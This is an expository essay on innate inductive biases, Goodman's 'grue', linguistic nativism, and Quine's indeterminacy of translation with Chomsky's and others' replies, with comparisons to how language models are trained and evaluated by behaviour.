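# Innate inductive biases and the limits of behavioural evidence in learning language

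## What does it mean for behaviour to leave open what was learned?

An inductive bias is whatever leads a learner to prefer one generalisation over others that fit its data equally well. The term comes from machine learning, but philosophers and linguists had already argued about the idea, mostly in connection with language. People learn a language from a limited sample of what others say, yet they come to understand and produce sentences that nobody has ever said to them, so they must have some inductive bias that takes them beyond the sample. In the 1960s, the philosopher W. V. O. Quine and the linguist Noam Chomsky disagreed about how much of this bias is innate, and about how much an observer can learn from speakers' behaviour. Developers of AI language models now face both questions, because they too train a learner on examples and then judge it by its behaviour.

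### A child, a linguist and a neural network

A child hears utterances together with the situations in which people make them. Linguists call this material the primary linguistic data, and it is not obviously a good basis for learning a grammar. Ramsey and Stich (1990), in *Connectionism and Three Levels of Nativism*, point out that it covers a tiny part of the sentences the child will later be able to judge, and that it includes slips of the tongue, unfinished thoughts and scraps of other languages. Hardly anyone tells the child that a sentence is ungrammatical, or that two sentences mean the same. Parents do correct children indirectly. Pearl (2021), in *Poverty of the Stimulus Without Tears*, gives the example of a child who says "I saw this penguin did what" and an adult who answers "Right, you saw what this penguin did". This helps only if the child notices that the adult was correcting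 the sentence, not just continuing the conversation.

A field linguist studying an undescribed language also starts from speech in its setting, but can soon make up a sentence and see whether a speaker accepts it, or ask whether two sentences mean the same thing. According to Ramsey and Stich, linguists rely heavily on such judgements when they choose between grammars, and children have to learn without them. The linguist also already speaks at least one language, which helps but may also cause errors.

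The third learner is a neural network, which consists of simple units joined by links of varying strength, called weights. Training changes these weights. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) describes the main steps for language models. In the first stage, pretraining, the network receives a stretch of text and gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of one. An algorithm called the optimiser then adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that really came next more probable, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The resulting network can continue almost any text but is not yet much use as an assistant, so developers train it further, largely through behavioural feedback. The model produces answers, and people, another model or an automatic check score them. The optimiser then changes the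 weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score depends only on the output, so two settings of the weights that produce the same answers get the same score, even if they produce them in different ways.

Griffiths and colleagues estimate that a human learner receives 10 million to 100 million words, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and (Large) Language Models* gives a figure of tens of trillions of tokens for recent models. Tokens and words are slightly different units, but the ratio is at least roughly a hundred thousand to one. But a model trained only on text gets none of the settings in which people spoke.

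### Counting the rules that fit

A toy example shows why a learner needs a bias as well as data. Suppose a learner has to work out which objects a new word applies to, and objects differ only in whether they are round, red or large. There are then 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of object. A rule for the word assigns a yes or a no to each kind, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

The learner now sees five of the eight objects and hears whether the word applies to each. Three answers remain open, so 2³ = 8 rules still fit the observations. For any unseen object, the word applies under four of these rules and not under the other four, because each rule has a counterpart that differs from it only on that object. A sixth observation leaves four rules, which split two to two on each remaining object, and a seventh leaves two, which disagree about the last object. A learner that gives all 256 possible rules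 equal weight has therefore memorised the answers it heard but has no basis for predicting the rest. The no-free-lunch theorems of learning theory generalise this result.

Two learners with biases do better, at least in that each reaches a conclusion. One considers only rules that list features an object must have or must lack ("round", "red and large", "not red"), of which there are 27. The other considers only rules that count features, requiring at least one, at least two, or all three of round, red and large. Exactly one rule of each kind fits the observations below.

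| Object | Observed answer | Rule "round" | Rule "at least two of the three" |
|---|---|---|---|
| round, red, large | yes | yes | yes |
| round, red, small | yes | yes | yes |
| round, not red, large | yes | yes | yes |
| not round, red, small | no | no | no |
| not round, not red, large | no | no | no |
| round, not red, small | unseen | yes | no |
| not round, red, large | unseen | no | yes |
| not round, not red, small | unseen | no | no |

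The same five observations leave each learner with a single rule. Both rules fit the data equally well, but they conflict on two of the three unseen objects. A bias that only makes a learner try some rules first, without excluding any, has a similar effect. In a smaller example from Griffiths and colleagues, two learners are told that the string "1,2 -> 3" is valid. One may guess that "3,4 -> 5" is also valid because it continues the pattern of numbers in order, while the other may guess "3,4 -> 3" because it shares more characters with the original.

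Before any bias comes in, the evidence fits several incompatible hypotheses, one of which may still be true. Philosophers call this underdetermination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* uses the textbook example of someone who has spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The total rules out six oranges but leaves open whether the person bought one orange and eight apples, two oranges and six apples, or some other combination. This underdetermination is transient because better evidence, such as a receipt, would settle the question. Some philosophers have argued that certain theories stay underdetermined by all possible evidence. Quine's indeterminacy of translation is a stronger thesis still. It holds that rival translations can fit every fact there is, so that none is uniquely right.

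The evidence that would decide between two hypotheses about a language may be possible in principle but hard for a learner to find. Pearl imagines a child choosing between a strict hypothesis about English, that question words such as "what" always go to the front of their clause, and a permissive one, that they may go to the front or stay where they are. "What did this penguin do?" fits both, as does every other ordinary English question, because the permissive hypothesis allows everything the strict one allows. The child could still reason that if question words were free to stay in place, some would have done so by now, and treat the absence of such questions as evidence against the permissive hypothesis. But this works only if the child already expects speakers to use the options their grammar allows, which is a further assumption the child brings to the data.

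### Why "choose the simplest rule" is not enough

In the 1950s, the American philosopher Nelson Goodman found a difficulty with the idea that a sensible learner's preference for simple rules is just good reasoning and hardly a bias. A thing is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before some future time *t*, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before *t*. Every emerald examined so far is green and therefore also grue, so the record supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally. Yet an emerald first examined after *t* would be green according to the first generalisation and blue according to the second.

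Goodman argued that whether a colour word needs a date in its definition depends on the words one starts with, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains. This was his reply to most people's objection that "grue" is a rigged word because its definition includes a date. Suppose "bleen" means blue if examined before *t* and green otherwise. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", since a green thing is grue if examined before *t* and bleen otherwise. The two vocabularies are exactly symmetrical, so no test of form or meaning shows which words are more legitimate. Judgements of simplicity have the same problem, because whether a rule counts as short and natural depends on the terms in which the learner states it.

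Goodman's own solution was entrenchment. People have made many predictions with "green" and none with "grue", and when two hypotheses have equally good records, the one with the better entrenched words prevails. This describes how people choose but does not independently prove that they choose well. It also attributes the bias to a community's history of using words, which seems right for a gemmologist but cannot fully explain the bias of an infant who has no such history yet.

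### Whether the bias is innate, and whether it is specific to language

A learner's need for a bias does not show that the bias is innate. Pearl notes that what a child brings to a given problem comes before the data for that problem, but the child may have learned it from other data the year before. That earlier learning also needs an explanation, and the chain of explanations eventually reaches something innate, since a kitten in the same house hears the same speech and does not learn to talk. In this weak sense, everyone agrees that children have an innate bias. Linguists are in a different position because many of the expectations that guide them come from knowing other languages and from professional training.

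A network's closest equivalents to an innate endowment are its architecture (the arrangement of units and links), its optimiser and its initial weights. Griffiths and colleagues conclude that pretraining can give a network an entirely different set of inductive biases from those of a network that starts from scratch. So by the time behavioural feedback begins, a model already generalises in ways it learned from text, which are not innate.

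Mameli and Bateson (2006) reviewed many proposed scientific definitions of "innate" and found none entirely satisfactory. Disputes about language can proceed without a perfect definition. Cain, in *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition*, describes the nativist as holding that knowledge is part of a person's initial state or develops from it without input from the environment. Dupre, in *Innateness and Language*, counts a trait as innate to the extent that its features do not come from the creature's interactions with the environment it perceives. On Dupre's account, an innate trait can appear late, as adult teeth do.

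Khalidi distinguishes innateness from domain specificity, which he defines as dedication to a restricted class of problems, and either can occur without the other. A general ability to spot patterns may be innate, while a proofreader's ability to spot misplaced commas is specific to written language and entirely learned. Linguistic nativism is the view that part of the innate contribution to language learning is specific to language. Pearl attributes much of the ill feeling in this field to writers who say "nativism" when they mean only this stronger view.

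Ramsey and Stich had complained of much the same confusion three decades earlier. They distinguished three claims. The first, which they called minimal nativism, is that children have a strongly biased innate mechanism. The second is that its biases go beyond anything an empiricist could accept, and the third is that the biases are specific to language. They noted that even the staunchest empiricist can accept minimal nativism. Empiricists today readily do, and Dupre describes the debate as having moved well beyond the "blank slate". The psychologist Michael Tomasello, perhaps the best-known critic of linguistic nativism, credits children with innate systems for recognising patterns, reading other minds, directing attention and cooperating. He denies only that any innate system is dedicated to acquiring language. The count of 256 rules cannot settle the disagreement between him and Chomsky,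 because it shows that a bias is needed but not where the bias comes from or what else it is good for.

### Behaviour as cause and behaviour as evidence

Behaviour plays two roles in these arguments. A child learns from other people's behaviour, and a psychologist must then infer what the child has learned from the child's own behaviour. These roles correspond to two claims that are easy to confuse. The causal claim is that behavioural data alone produce what is learned. The evidential claim is that a learner's behaviour shows an observer what it has learned. Either claim can be false while the other is true.

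In the toy case the causal claim is false, because the same five observations led one learner to "round" and the other to "at least two". The evidential claim is closer to true. An observer who tests the learners only on the five training objects cannot tell them apart, but one who knows both biases can do so with one more question, about the small round object that is not red. An observer who knows nothing about the biases can ask about all eight objects and write down the learner's full rule. This is impossible with a real language, because the number of sentences one could ask about is unlimited. The observer must generalise from a sample of the learner's behaviour, and so needs an inductive bias too.

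Even a complete set of answers would not show how a learner produced them. A learner that gives the "at least two" answers may be counting features, or it may have stored a list of eight objects with a yes or a no beside each. Rule systems that work differently but give the same output in every case are extensionally equivalent, and no test of their outputs can distinguish them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies this point to language models. BERT, an early language model, was nearly perfect at matching verbs to their subjects, even with distracting nouns in between, but that result does not establish that it used anything like an English speaker's rule. Nativist arguments concern what people know about their language, and a model could match what people say while representing the language differently.

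How much a difference in what two systems learned matters depends on whether it ever affects their behaviour. If the systems are extensionally equivalent, meaning they give the same output for every input, the difference will never matter to someone who cares only about outputs. But most systems that agree on a test are not extensionally equivalent, and they may give different outputs on inputs unlike those used in training (out-of-distribution inputs). Two systems can both score perfectly on the test whether or not they are extensionally equivalent.

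## What did Quine argue about translating an unknown language?

In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) considered a linguist living among people whose language no outsider has studied, with no shared language, interpreter, dictionary or related language to go by. He called the linguist's task radical translation. He knew that linguists hardly ever face it in this extreme form, because they can nearly always recruit a chain of people who speak neighbouring languages. He chose the extreme case because it separates what the evidence contributes to a translation from what the translator contributes. The evidence consists only of what affects the speakers' senses and what they then do and say.

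Quine concluded that two linguists could write translation manuals that both fit everything the speakers are disposed to say but give conflicting translations of countless sentences. He held that neither manual would then be the correct one.

### Recognising yes and no

In Quine's example, a rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess. Listening for further utterances is a poor way to test this guess. Suppose the language has one-word sentences that mean "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit". People volunteer one remark at a time, so the linguist hears each sentence on different occasions and never learns that the person who said "Rabbit" would also have agreed to "Animal". The linguist therefore has to ask "Gavagai?" in many situations and see whether people agree.

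The linguist must be able to recognise agreement, and gestures can mislead. Suppose speakers keep answering the linguist's questions with "Evet" or "Yok", and the linguist doesn't know which means yes. Quine suggests repeating a speaker's own remark back as a question, since people will mostly agree with what they have just said. The linguist can also reply "Evet" or "Yok" to people's remarks and see which disturbs them less. If all the later work goes badly, the linguist can return to this step and guess again.

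The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka objected that some tribe might have no standard expression for assent. In *Replies*, Quine (1968) agreed and gave the Germans, the French and the Japanese as examples. A German says "ja" to affirm a positive question but "doch" to contradict a negative one. More importantly, Quine conceded that identifying assent and dissent involves the same kind of guesswork as the later stages of translation, so some indeterminacy is present before the linguist has translated any words.

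### Stimulus meaning

Once the linguist can recognise the signs for yes and no, they can study what prompts each one. Quine calls these prompts stimulations, which are patterns of sensory input up to some fixed duration, such as the changing light that reaches the eyes over a few seconds. He chose stimulations rather than objects such as rabbits because a good fake rabbit would get the same answer as a real one, and a real rabbit in bad light might get a different one.

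For a given speaker at a given time, a stimulation *s* belongs to the affirmative stimulus meaning of a sentence if there is another stimulation *s′* such that the speaker would dissent from the sentence after *s′* and then assent to it after *s*. The negative stimulus meaning is defined the same way, with "assent" and "dissent" exchanged. The stimulus meaning of the sentence is the pair of these sets.

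Quine includes the second stimulation, *s′*, to make sure that *s* changes the answer. Suppose the sentence means that someone is away tracking a giraffe. If he is away all day, a speaker will agree to the sentence all day, whatever is in view, so the things in view should not count as part of its meaning. Quine calls sentences like "Gavagai" occasion sentences, because the speaker needs a new stimulation each time before answering.

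Stimulus meaning includes what a speaker would say under stimulations that never happen, so the linguist can only sample it and extrapolate. Quine accepted this as ordinary induction. The linguist's guess that "Gavagai" and "Rabbit" have roughly the same stimulus meaning is either right or wrong.

Even here the match is only approximate. A speaker who saw rabbits nearby an hour ago may assent to "Gavagai?" when the grass moves, while the linguist sees only moving grass. Speakers may also recognise a half-hidden rabbit by a local fly that stays near rabbits. One could say that the fly has become part of what "Gavagai" means, or that the speakers merely know something about rabbits that the linguist does not. Quine thought that nothing in their behaviour distinguishes the two descriptions. In practice the linguist attributes small mismatches to unknown interference and carries on translating.

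Assent to some sentences depends much more on background knowledge than assent to others. Speakers can decide whether to assent to "Red" from little except what is in view, but when a man walks past, whether they assent to "Bachelor" depends almost entirely on what they already know about him. Two speakers with different friends will therefore give very different answers to "Bachelor". An occasion sentence is more observational the more closely its stimulus meanings agree from speaker to speaker. Quine accepted stimulus meaning as a reasonable notion of meaning for highly observational sentences, or observation sentences for short.

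### Analytical hypotheses

Quine listed what the linguist can establish by asking for assent and dissent:

- translations of observation sentences;
- the words for "not", "and" and "or" (a word expresses negation, for example, if adding it to a short sentence turns assent into dissent and dissent into assent);
- which sentences people accept, or reject, whatever they experience;
- whether two occasion sentences have the same stimulus meaning for one speaker, even when the linguist cannot translate either of them.

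If linguists settle down and learn the language as a child would, they can also translate sentences like "Bachelor" by noticing when they themselves would give the same answer in both languages. But this still leaves most of the language untranslated, including nearly everything people say about the distant past, the gods or the causes of disease.

To reach these sentences, the linguist cuts utterances into short recurring pieces, treats the pieces as words, and pairs the words and their constructions with English ones. These pairings, the analytical hypotheses, amount to a dictionary and a grammar, and they yield an English translation for each of the infinitely many sentences in the language. They should agree with the results in the list above, though Quine allowed exceptions that made the system simpler. A linguist might translate an unshakeable local belief as "All rabbits are men reincarnate",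 which English speakers do not accept at all. Quine thought this defensible only if avoiding it would make the manual much more complicated, since a very strange belief usually indicates a bad translation.

The hypotheses come from English. The linguist notices that part of a foreign sentence seems to work like some English word or ending, and extends the parallel. Quine described this as "catapulting oneself into the jungle language by the momentum of the home language". The linguist acquired the inductive bias used here by learning English.

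### Rabbits or parts of rabbits

"Gavagai" is both a sentence and a word. The sentence can be translated well as "There's a rabbit" or something close to it. This doesn't show that the word is true of rabbits. It might be true of undetached rabbit parts, such as an ear that is still on the rabbit, or of rabbit stages, which are brief segments of a rabbit's life. It might even name the single scattered object made up of all rabbits, or the abstract property of rabbithood. Whenever one of these is present, so are the others, and the sentence has the same stimulus meaning in each case.

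Pointing does not show whether "gavagai" means "rabbit" or "rabbit part", because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part of it. The linguist could ask whether one gavagai is the same as another, but what the answer shows depends on how the linguist has translated "is the same as". Suppose the linguist has given that translation to "plik", a word invented for this example. The linguist touches a rabbit's ear, then its hind foot, and asks whether the first gavagai is plik the second. The speaker says yes. If the translation is right, gavagais are not rabbit parts, since an ear is not a foot. But if "plik" means "is part of the same rabbit as", the speaker has correctly said that the ear and the foot belong to one rabbit, and gavagais could still be rabbit parts.

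Counting does not rule out the rabbit-part translation either, because counting also relies on sameness. Suppose two rabbits are in view, the linguist asks how many gavagais there are, and the speaker says two, although there are many rabbit parts. "There are exactly two gavagais" means that there is a gavagai *x* and a gavagai *y*, *x* is not plik *y*, and every gavagai is plik *x* or plik *y*. If "gavagai" means "rabbit part" and "plik" means "belongs to the same rabbit as", the sentence means that two rabbit parts in view belong to different rabbits, and every rabbit part in view belongs to the same rabbit as one or the other. This is true exactly when there are two rabbits in view.

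| Question | Speaker's answer | "Rabbit" and "same as" | "Rabbit part" and "same as" | "Rabbit part" and "part of the same rabbit as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ear and foot of one rabbit: plik? | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Ears of two different rabbits: plik? | no | no | no | no |
| Two rabbits in view: how many gavagais? | two | two | very many | two |

Only the mixed scheme in the fourth column gives wrong answers. Quine made the same kind of adjustment for rabbit stages, translating the word for sameness as "are stages of the same animal". A translator can keep either reading of "gavagai" by adjusting the translation of other expressions.

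A linguist would choose "rabbit" without hesitation, expecting people to have a short word for the whole animal rather than for its undetached parts. Quine approved of this habit but objected to treating the expectation as a discovery about the speakers, because the linguist had assumed it from the start and never tested it.

### Evans and the white foot

Sameness does more than settle counts. If *x* is the same thing as *y*, then anything true of *x* is true of *y*. "Part of the same rabbit as" lacks this property: on a brown rabbit with one white foot, the foot and the ear are parts of the same rabbit, but only the foot is white. In "Identity and Predication" (1975), the philosopher Gareth Evans looked for trouble of this kind. Williams (2007), in *Gavagai again*, sets out his argument as a trilemma about the word for "white", on the assumption that "gavagai" is true of undetached rabbit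 parts:

- If "white" is true of white things, then our brown rabbit makes "white gavagai" true, because its foot is a white rabbit part.
- If "white" is true only of parts of white rabbits, "white gavagai" comes out right but "white house" comes out wrong.
- If "white" is true of parts of any white thing, houses are fine again, but a white foot is part of a white thing (itself, for one), so the brown rabbit makes "white gavagai" true once more.

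Jerry Fodor added a related case in 1993. An attached ear is an undetached part of a rabbit and also, trivially, a part of an ear. A translator who interprets both nouns in terms of parts therefore seems committed to saying that something is both a rabbit and an ear.

Quine had left room for a reply, because he did not require analytical hypotheses to pair single words with single words and he allowed them to treat a word differently in different contexts. A translator can leave "white" alone and reinterpret the combination of adjective and noun, so that "white gavagai" means "undetached part of a white rabbit". The brown rabbit then causes no difficulty, and a parallel rule can cover houses. But such repairs must also work when adjectives combine with tenses, names and words like "every", and one example does not make it obvious that they do. Williams observes that the literature contained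 no detailed account of the alternative interpretations, so he develops them for a fragment of English that can express time and possibility. In one version "rabbit" is true of whole rabbits extended through time, in another of momentary slices of them, and in the third of their smallest parts. Evans had admitted that he had tried only some plausible candidates and had not ruled out every scheme.

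The remaining dispute is over how much simplicity should count. On Williams's reading, Evans's more basic complaint was that Quine ignored simplicity as a constraint on theories of meaning. A translator who takes gavagais to be rabbits needs no special rule for adjectives. Evans treats this as evidence that the speakers are talking about rabbits, much as simplicity counts in favour of a theory's truth in any science. Quine sees it as a good reason to use that translation manual but not as evidence that the manual is true, because he thinks there is no fact here that could make it true.

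### Proxy functions

The scheme of rabbit parts has problems because one rabbit has many parts, and a single part can belong to several larger things. Quine's essay "Ontological Relativity" (1968) uses a device that avoids both problems. In *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*, Reynolds calls it Quine's favourite argument for the inscrutability of reference, the thesis that nothing settles what individual terms refer to.

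A proxy function assigns each object one object as its proxy, and no two objects share a proxy. It can be used to reinterpret a language so that every name refers to the proxy of the thing it used to name, and every predicate is true of the proxies of the things it used to be true of. In one of Quine's later examples, a cat's name refers to the whole universe except the cat.

A universe of three objects can show how this works. It contains a rabbit named Robin, a dog named Duke and a tree named Oak. The language has two predicates, "is an animal" and "chases". Duke chases Robin, and there is no other chasing. The rabbit's proxy is the dog, the dog's proxy is the tree, and the tree's proxy is the rabbit.

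| Expression | Ordinary interpretation | Proxy interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Robin" | the rabbit | the dog |
| "Duke" | the dog | the tree |
| "Oak" | the tree | the rabbit |
| "is an animal" | true of the rabbit and the dog | true of the dog and the tree |
| "chases" | true of the dog and the rabbit, in that order | true of the tree and the dog, in that order |

"Robin is an animal" is true on both the ordinary and the proxy interpretation, because the rabbit is on the first list for "is an animal" and the dog is on the second. "Oak is an animal" is false on both, because the tree is missing from the first list and the rabbit from the second. "Duke chases Robin" stays true, and "Robin chases Duke" stays false. "Everything that chases something is an animal" also stays true, although the only chaser is now the tree.

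The result holds for every sentence of this small language. Write *f*(*x*) for the proxy of *x*. An object *x* is on the old list for a predicate exactly when *f*(*x*) is on the new list, because no other object shares the proxy *f*(*x*). The same is true of ordered pairs, so all the basic sentences keep their truth values. Sentences built from them with "not", "and" or "or" do too, since their truth depends only on the truth of their components. If a sentence that begins with "something" is true on the ordinary interpretation, some object *x* satisfies the rest of it, and *f*(*x*) satisfies the rest on the proxy interpretation. The converse holds because every object in this universe is the proxy of some object. "Everything" is definable as "not something not", and longer sentences are built by repeating these steps.

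Pointing at the rabbit would not reveal the switch either, because "that" can refer to the proxy of whatever the speaker points at. Evans's and Fodor's cases don't rule out the switch either. An ear and a rabbit are different objects, so they have different proxies, and something is the proxy of both a white thing and a rabbit exactly when it is the proxy of a white rabbit.

The proxy argument also has a weakness. Many philosophers think that a name refers to something partly because that thing causes people to use the name as they do. Williams points out that rabbits, rabbit stages and rabbit parts all occur in the same places, so requiring a causal link does not obviously settle which of them a word refers to. The requirement does seem to rule out Oak's being a rabbit, or a cat's name referring to everything except the cat. One reply is that the word "causes" can be reinterpreted with the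 proxy function too. Few opponents accept this, because they hold that reference depends on causation itself, however anyone interprets the word.

### Conflicting translations of whole sentences

The rabbit and proxy arguments do not change the truth values of whole sentences. Quine intended the indeterminacy of translation as a stronger claim, that two manuals could translate the same foreign sentence into English sentences that conflict, and possibly even differ in truth value, without any possible behaviour of the speakers favouring either manual. Quine later remarked that "gavagai" had become the symbol of this thesis but was not an example of it, because the sentence "Gavagai" has a firm translation.

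Quine never produced a real example of two rival systems of analytical hypotheses. He explained that this would require translating an entire language from scratch a second time, ignoring everything the first attempt had established. He argued more generally that few sentences have independent evidence and the analytical hypotheses have to cover all the rest, so there must be room for rival systems. He wrote that there "can be no doubt" of this, but his argument does not justify that much confidence. A manual has to translate infinitely many sentences using a manageable number of rules, and Quine did not prove that more than one manual can do this and also fit all the behaviour.

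Gilbert Harman gave an example from mathematics, where talk of numbers can be translated into talk of sets in several ways. In one standard system each number is the set of all smaller numbers, so 3 is a member of 5. In another, each number after zero is the set that contains only its predecessor, so 3 is not a member of 5. Both give the right results for all of arithmetic. Quine liked the example but agreed with Harman that it was limited, because the sentences on which the two translations disagree, such as "3 is a member of 5", had no clear truth value before translation.

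Quine also improved his statement of the thesis in his discussion with Harman. In 1960 he had mostly said that the rival translations were not equivalent in any plausible sense, which relied on the notion of equivalence in meaning that he was questioning. He now claimed only that each translator would reject some of the other's translations.

### Is translation worse off than physics?

Any interesting science goes beyond its data, so what is special about translation? Chomsky, whom Quine quotes at length in his reply, thought that Quine was letting physicists hold tentative theories but forbidding linguists to. If the problem was only the usual gap between theory and evidence, Chomsky asked, "why should all of this occasion any surprise or concern?"

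Quine accepted much of the comparison between translation and physics. More than one translation manual fits all possible observations of speech, just as more than one physical theory fits all possible observations of nature. A linguist reporting what someone said works within the current manual, as a physicist answering questions works within the current theory.

Quine argued that even if we took present-day physics as settled and knew every other truth about nature, including unobservable truths and truths about the future, all this would still not determine which translation manual is right. He therefore called the indeterminacy of translation "parallel but additional" to the underdetermination of physics. The shopper with the apples and oranges bought a particular combination, even if the receipt is lost, but Quine claimed that for many sentences there is no fact about which translation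 is correct.

The argument then depends on what the whole truth about nature includes. If it includes facts about what people mean, it trivially settles which translation is correct. Chomsky's side can say that a linguist's hypotheses about the structure of a speaker's mind are hypotheses about nature like any others, so the true ones are part of that truth. Quine gave a partial answer in *Word and Object*. He granted that some neural condition might link each sentence in a bilingual person's brain to its translation, but replied that a second bilingual could speak both languages in just the same way and have different links. The neural facts would then show which translation manual each person uses, without making either manual correct. This is a good answer to someone who looks for meaning in the links between two languages, but a weaker one to someone who looks for it in how a single speaker's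 brain represents rabbits.

Scott Soames raised a further objection, which Byrne explains in *Soames on Quine and Davidson*. Soames takes Quine to argue that if anything settles translation, the physical truths do, and that they do not. But "settle" can mean two things. It can mean that the meanings could not have been different while the physical truths stayed the same. The first premise is then plausible, but Quine has given no reason to believe the second. Or it can mean that one could deduce the meanings from the physical truths by reasoning alone. Nobody can do that, but nobody can deduce from physics that Soames owns a blue car either, and that doesn't make it indeterminate whether he owns one. Byrne agrees that this version of the argument proves far too much, so he doubts it is the best one to attribute to Quine.

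### Does the thesis depend on behaviourism?

Byrne prefers a version of the argument that uses behaviour in place of physics. It holds that if anything settles translation, facts about behaviour do, but they don't, so nothing does. Soames grants that behaviour leaves translation open but asks why one should believe that only behaviour could settle it. Quine argued for this claim in a later passage that Byrne quotes, where he says that a psychologist may choose whether to be a behaviourist but a linguist "has no choice". He reasoned that each of us learns a language by observing what other people do and having them correct us, so there can be nothing in meaning beyond what such behaviour shows.

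Byrne points out that this does not follow. People learned that atoms exist from things they could observe, yet the existence of atoms does not consist in facts about what anyone observes. A child whose only evidence is behaviour might likewise discover that "rabbit" refers to rabbits, even if behaviour is not what makes the word refer to them. Dolan (1967) had already argued that the indeterminacy thesis does not follow from Quine's account of radical translation.

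Soames also doubts that a strict behaviourist is entitled to the notion of stimulus meaning, since Quine defines it by assent, and assenting to a sentence seems to mean showing that one believes it. Byrne suggests instead that a speaker assents to a sentence when a disposition to utter it is part of what causes the speaker's response. Dissent is harder to define. It cannot be defined as assent to the negation, because Quine uses dissent to identify the foreign word for "not". Byrne thinks a Quinean could manage with assent and a partial test for dissent, though the translation of "not" would then also be somewhat indeterminate.

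It is debatable how strict a behaviourist Quine was. He told Harman that he was "as behavioristic as anyone in his right mind could be", but in the same reply he accepted beliefs as hypothetical states of the nervous system. The most promising defence of his argument therefore drops the narrow notion of behaviour. Byrne replaces it with facts about how people use words, and mentions Vann McGee's view that there is a plausible case for indeterminacy even if use includes silent thinking. This defence needs the right notion of use. If use covers only outward behaviour, it is doubtful that it must settle translation, but if it includes using "rabbit" to refer to rabbits, it settles translation at once. Byrne thinks some notion in between might make the argument work, but does not supply one.

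### What speakers know about their own meanings

Quine applied his thesis to familiar languages as well as remote ones. He held that a sufficiently perverse translator could reinterpret a neighbour's English so that the neighbour seemed to hold bizarre opinions, and still fit everything the neighbour is disposed to say. We normally avoid this by translating our neighbours' words into the same words of our own.

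Soames concluded that on Quine's view no word refers to anything and nobody ever asserts anything, which would make the view impossible to assert. Byrne thinks this misstates Quine's claim. If there is no fact of the matter about whether "rabbit" refers to rabbits, we should accept neither the sentence "'Rabbit' refers to rabbits" nor its denial. Byrne concedes that this only softens the problem, because Quine still could not accept "Sometimes someone asserts something", even though he would make that sentence true by asserting his own view.

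In "Indeterminacy, Empiricism, and the First Person" (1987), John Searle agreed with Quine that behaviourism leads to indeterminacy, but took this to refute behaviourism. He argued that if the thesis holds for strangers, it holds for each of us. But people who say "rabbit" know, without observing their own behaviour, that they mean rabbits and not undetached rabbit parts. He concluded that behaviour does not settle all the facts about meaning, so a stranger's words can also have a definite meaning even if a linguist cannot discover it.

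Quine answered that in our own language we take our words at face value. In the later book that Byrne quotes, he wrote that "rabbit" denotes "rabbits, whatever they are". He can therefore let Searle say, "I mean rabbits, not rabbit parts." A thorough proxy function would reinterpret "rabbits", "parts" and "mean" together, and the sentence would still be true. Mental images do not obviously help either, because a picture of a rabbit is also a picture of its visible parts.

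Searle can reply that he was relying on what he understands by the sentence, and that reinterpreting the words doesn't affect this. He and Quine then disagree about whether introspection gives people direct knowledge of what their words refer to, or only supplies more words and images that need interpreting. Searle thought introspection so obviously gives this knowledge that no argument was needed. Quine's view that it doesn't is consistent, but he could not establish it without assuming that meaning must be publicly observable.

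## How much innate bias did Quine accept, and why did Chomsky object?

Quine accepted a great deal of innate bias, and said that the behaviourist is "knowingly and cheerfully up to his neck" in innate machinery. Many readers nevertheless assumed that he took the newborn mind for a blank slate, because he wanted public evidence for every claim about meaning. King (2024), in *Large Language Models and the Rationalist-Empiricist Debate*, describes the picture that took hold, with Chomsky as a modern Descartes and with Quine and the behaviourist psychologist B. F. Skinner as the heirs of John Locke. In a passage from 1975 that King quotes, Chomsky wrote that no rational person denies innate structure. For him, the question was whether that structure is a passive system that accumulates data and forms habits, or an active one that is itself a source of linguistic knowledge.

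### Quality space

In *Word and Object*, Quine imagines an infant who happens to babble "Mama" as the mother's face comes into view. The mother is pleased and rewards the child. A breeze was also blowing, so the reward makes the child a little more likely to say "Mama" at the next breeze as well as when the face next appears. Psychologists call this strengthening of a response conditioning. Saying "Mama" at later breezes brings no reward, so the response to breezes dies out, which psychologists call extinction.

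This can only work if the child already finds some stimulations more alike than others. The mother's face looks different from every angle. If each view were as unlike the others as a view of the wall, a dozen rewards would not help with the thirteenth view. Likewise, if red things did not already seem alike, a dozen rewards for saying "red" at them would leave the child no readier to say it of another red thing than of a blue one. Quine called a learner's dispositions to treat some stimulations as more alike than others a quality space. Training can reshape a quality space but cannot create one from nothing, because training already requires a standard of similarity. So part of the quality space must be innate. This also helps with Goodman's puzzle about "grue", since an infant who has never used colour words can still generalise to green things if they already seem alike.

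An experimenter could map a child's quality space by watching how the child generalises. Suppose the experimenter rewards the child for saying "red" when shown crimson, discourages it for yellow, and then shows pink and orange. A child who says "red" for the pink but not for the orange treats crimson as closer to pink than to orange. The tests can also detect differences that the child does not notice. If the child can tell A from C but cannot tell either from B, then B must differ slightly from both, because if B were identical to A, the child could tell it from C.

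Each test only compares two distances. Quine thought the experimenter should collect many comparisons before asking how many dimensions a space needs to fit them. He also saw that a single space might not be enough. A child learning "ball" may extend the word from a red ball to a green ball but not to a red kerchief, which puts the red ball nearer to the green ball. The same child, learning "red", may extend that word from the red ball to the kerchief but not to the green ball, which puts the red ball nearer to the kerchief. No single measure of distance fits both results, so similarity may have to be measured in several respects. Rewards will eventually teach the child which respect matters for a given word, but something else has to guide the first guess.

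The philosopher Donald Davidson warned Quine that the tests might shape the quality space they were meant to reveal. Quine suggested giving many children the tests in different orders. If the children's spaces were still alike, the tests had probably not produced them. As he recognised, this method would miss any innate feature that varies from one child to another.

### Chomsky's charge of a narrowly Humean theory

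Chomsky (1968), in *Quine's Empirical Assumptions*, called Quine's account perhaps the clearest recent version of "a narrowly Humean theory of language acquisition". The philosopher David Hume had explained much of thought by the association of ideas. Quine had written that people's theories, including common sense, consist of sentences linked by conditioning to one another and to non-verbal stimuli. Chomsky took this as a factual claim about what speakers know. By his count, Quine's learner was born with a quality space, the logic of words like "not" and "and", some primitive forms of induction and the ability to form arbitrary associations, none of which is specific to grammar.

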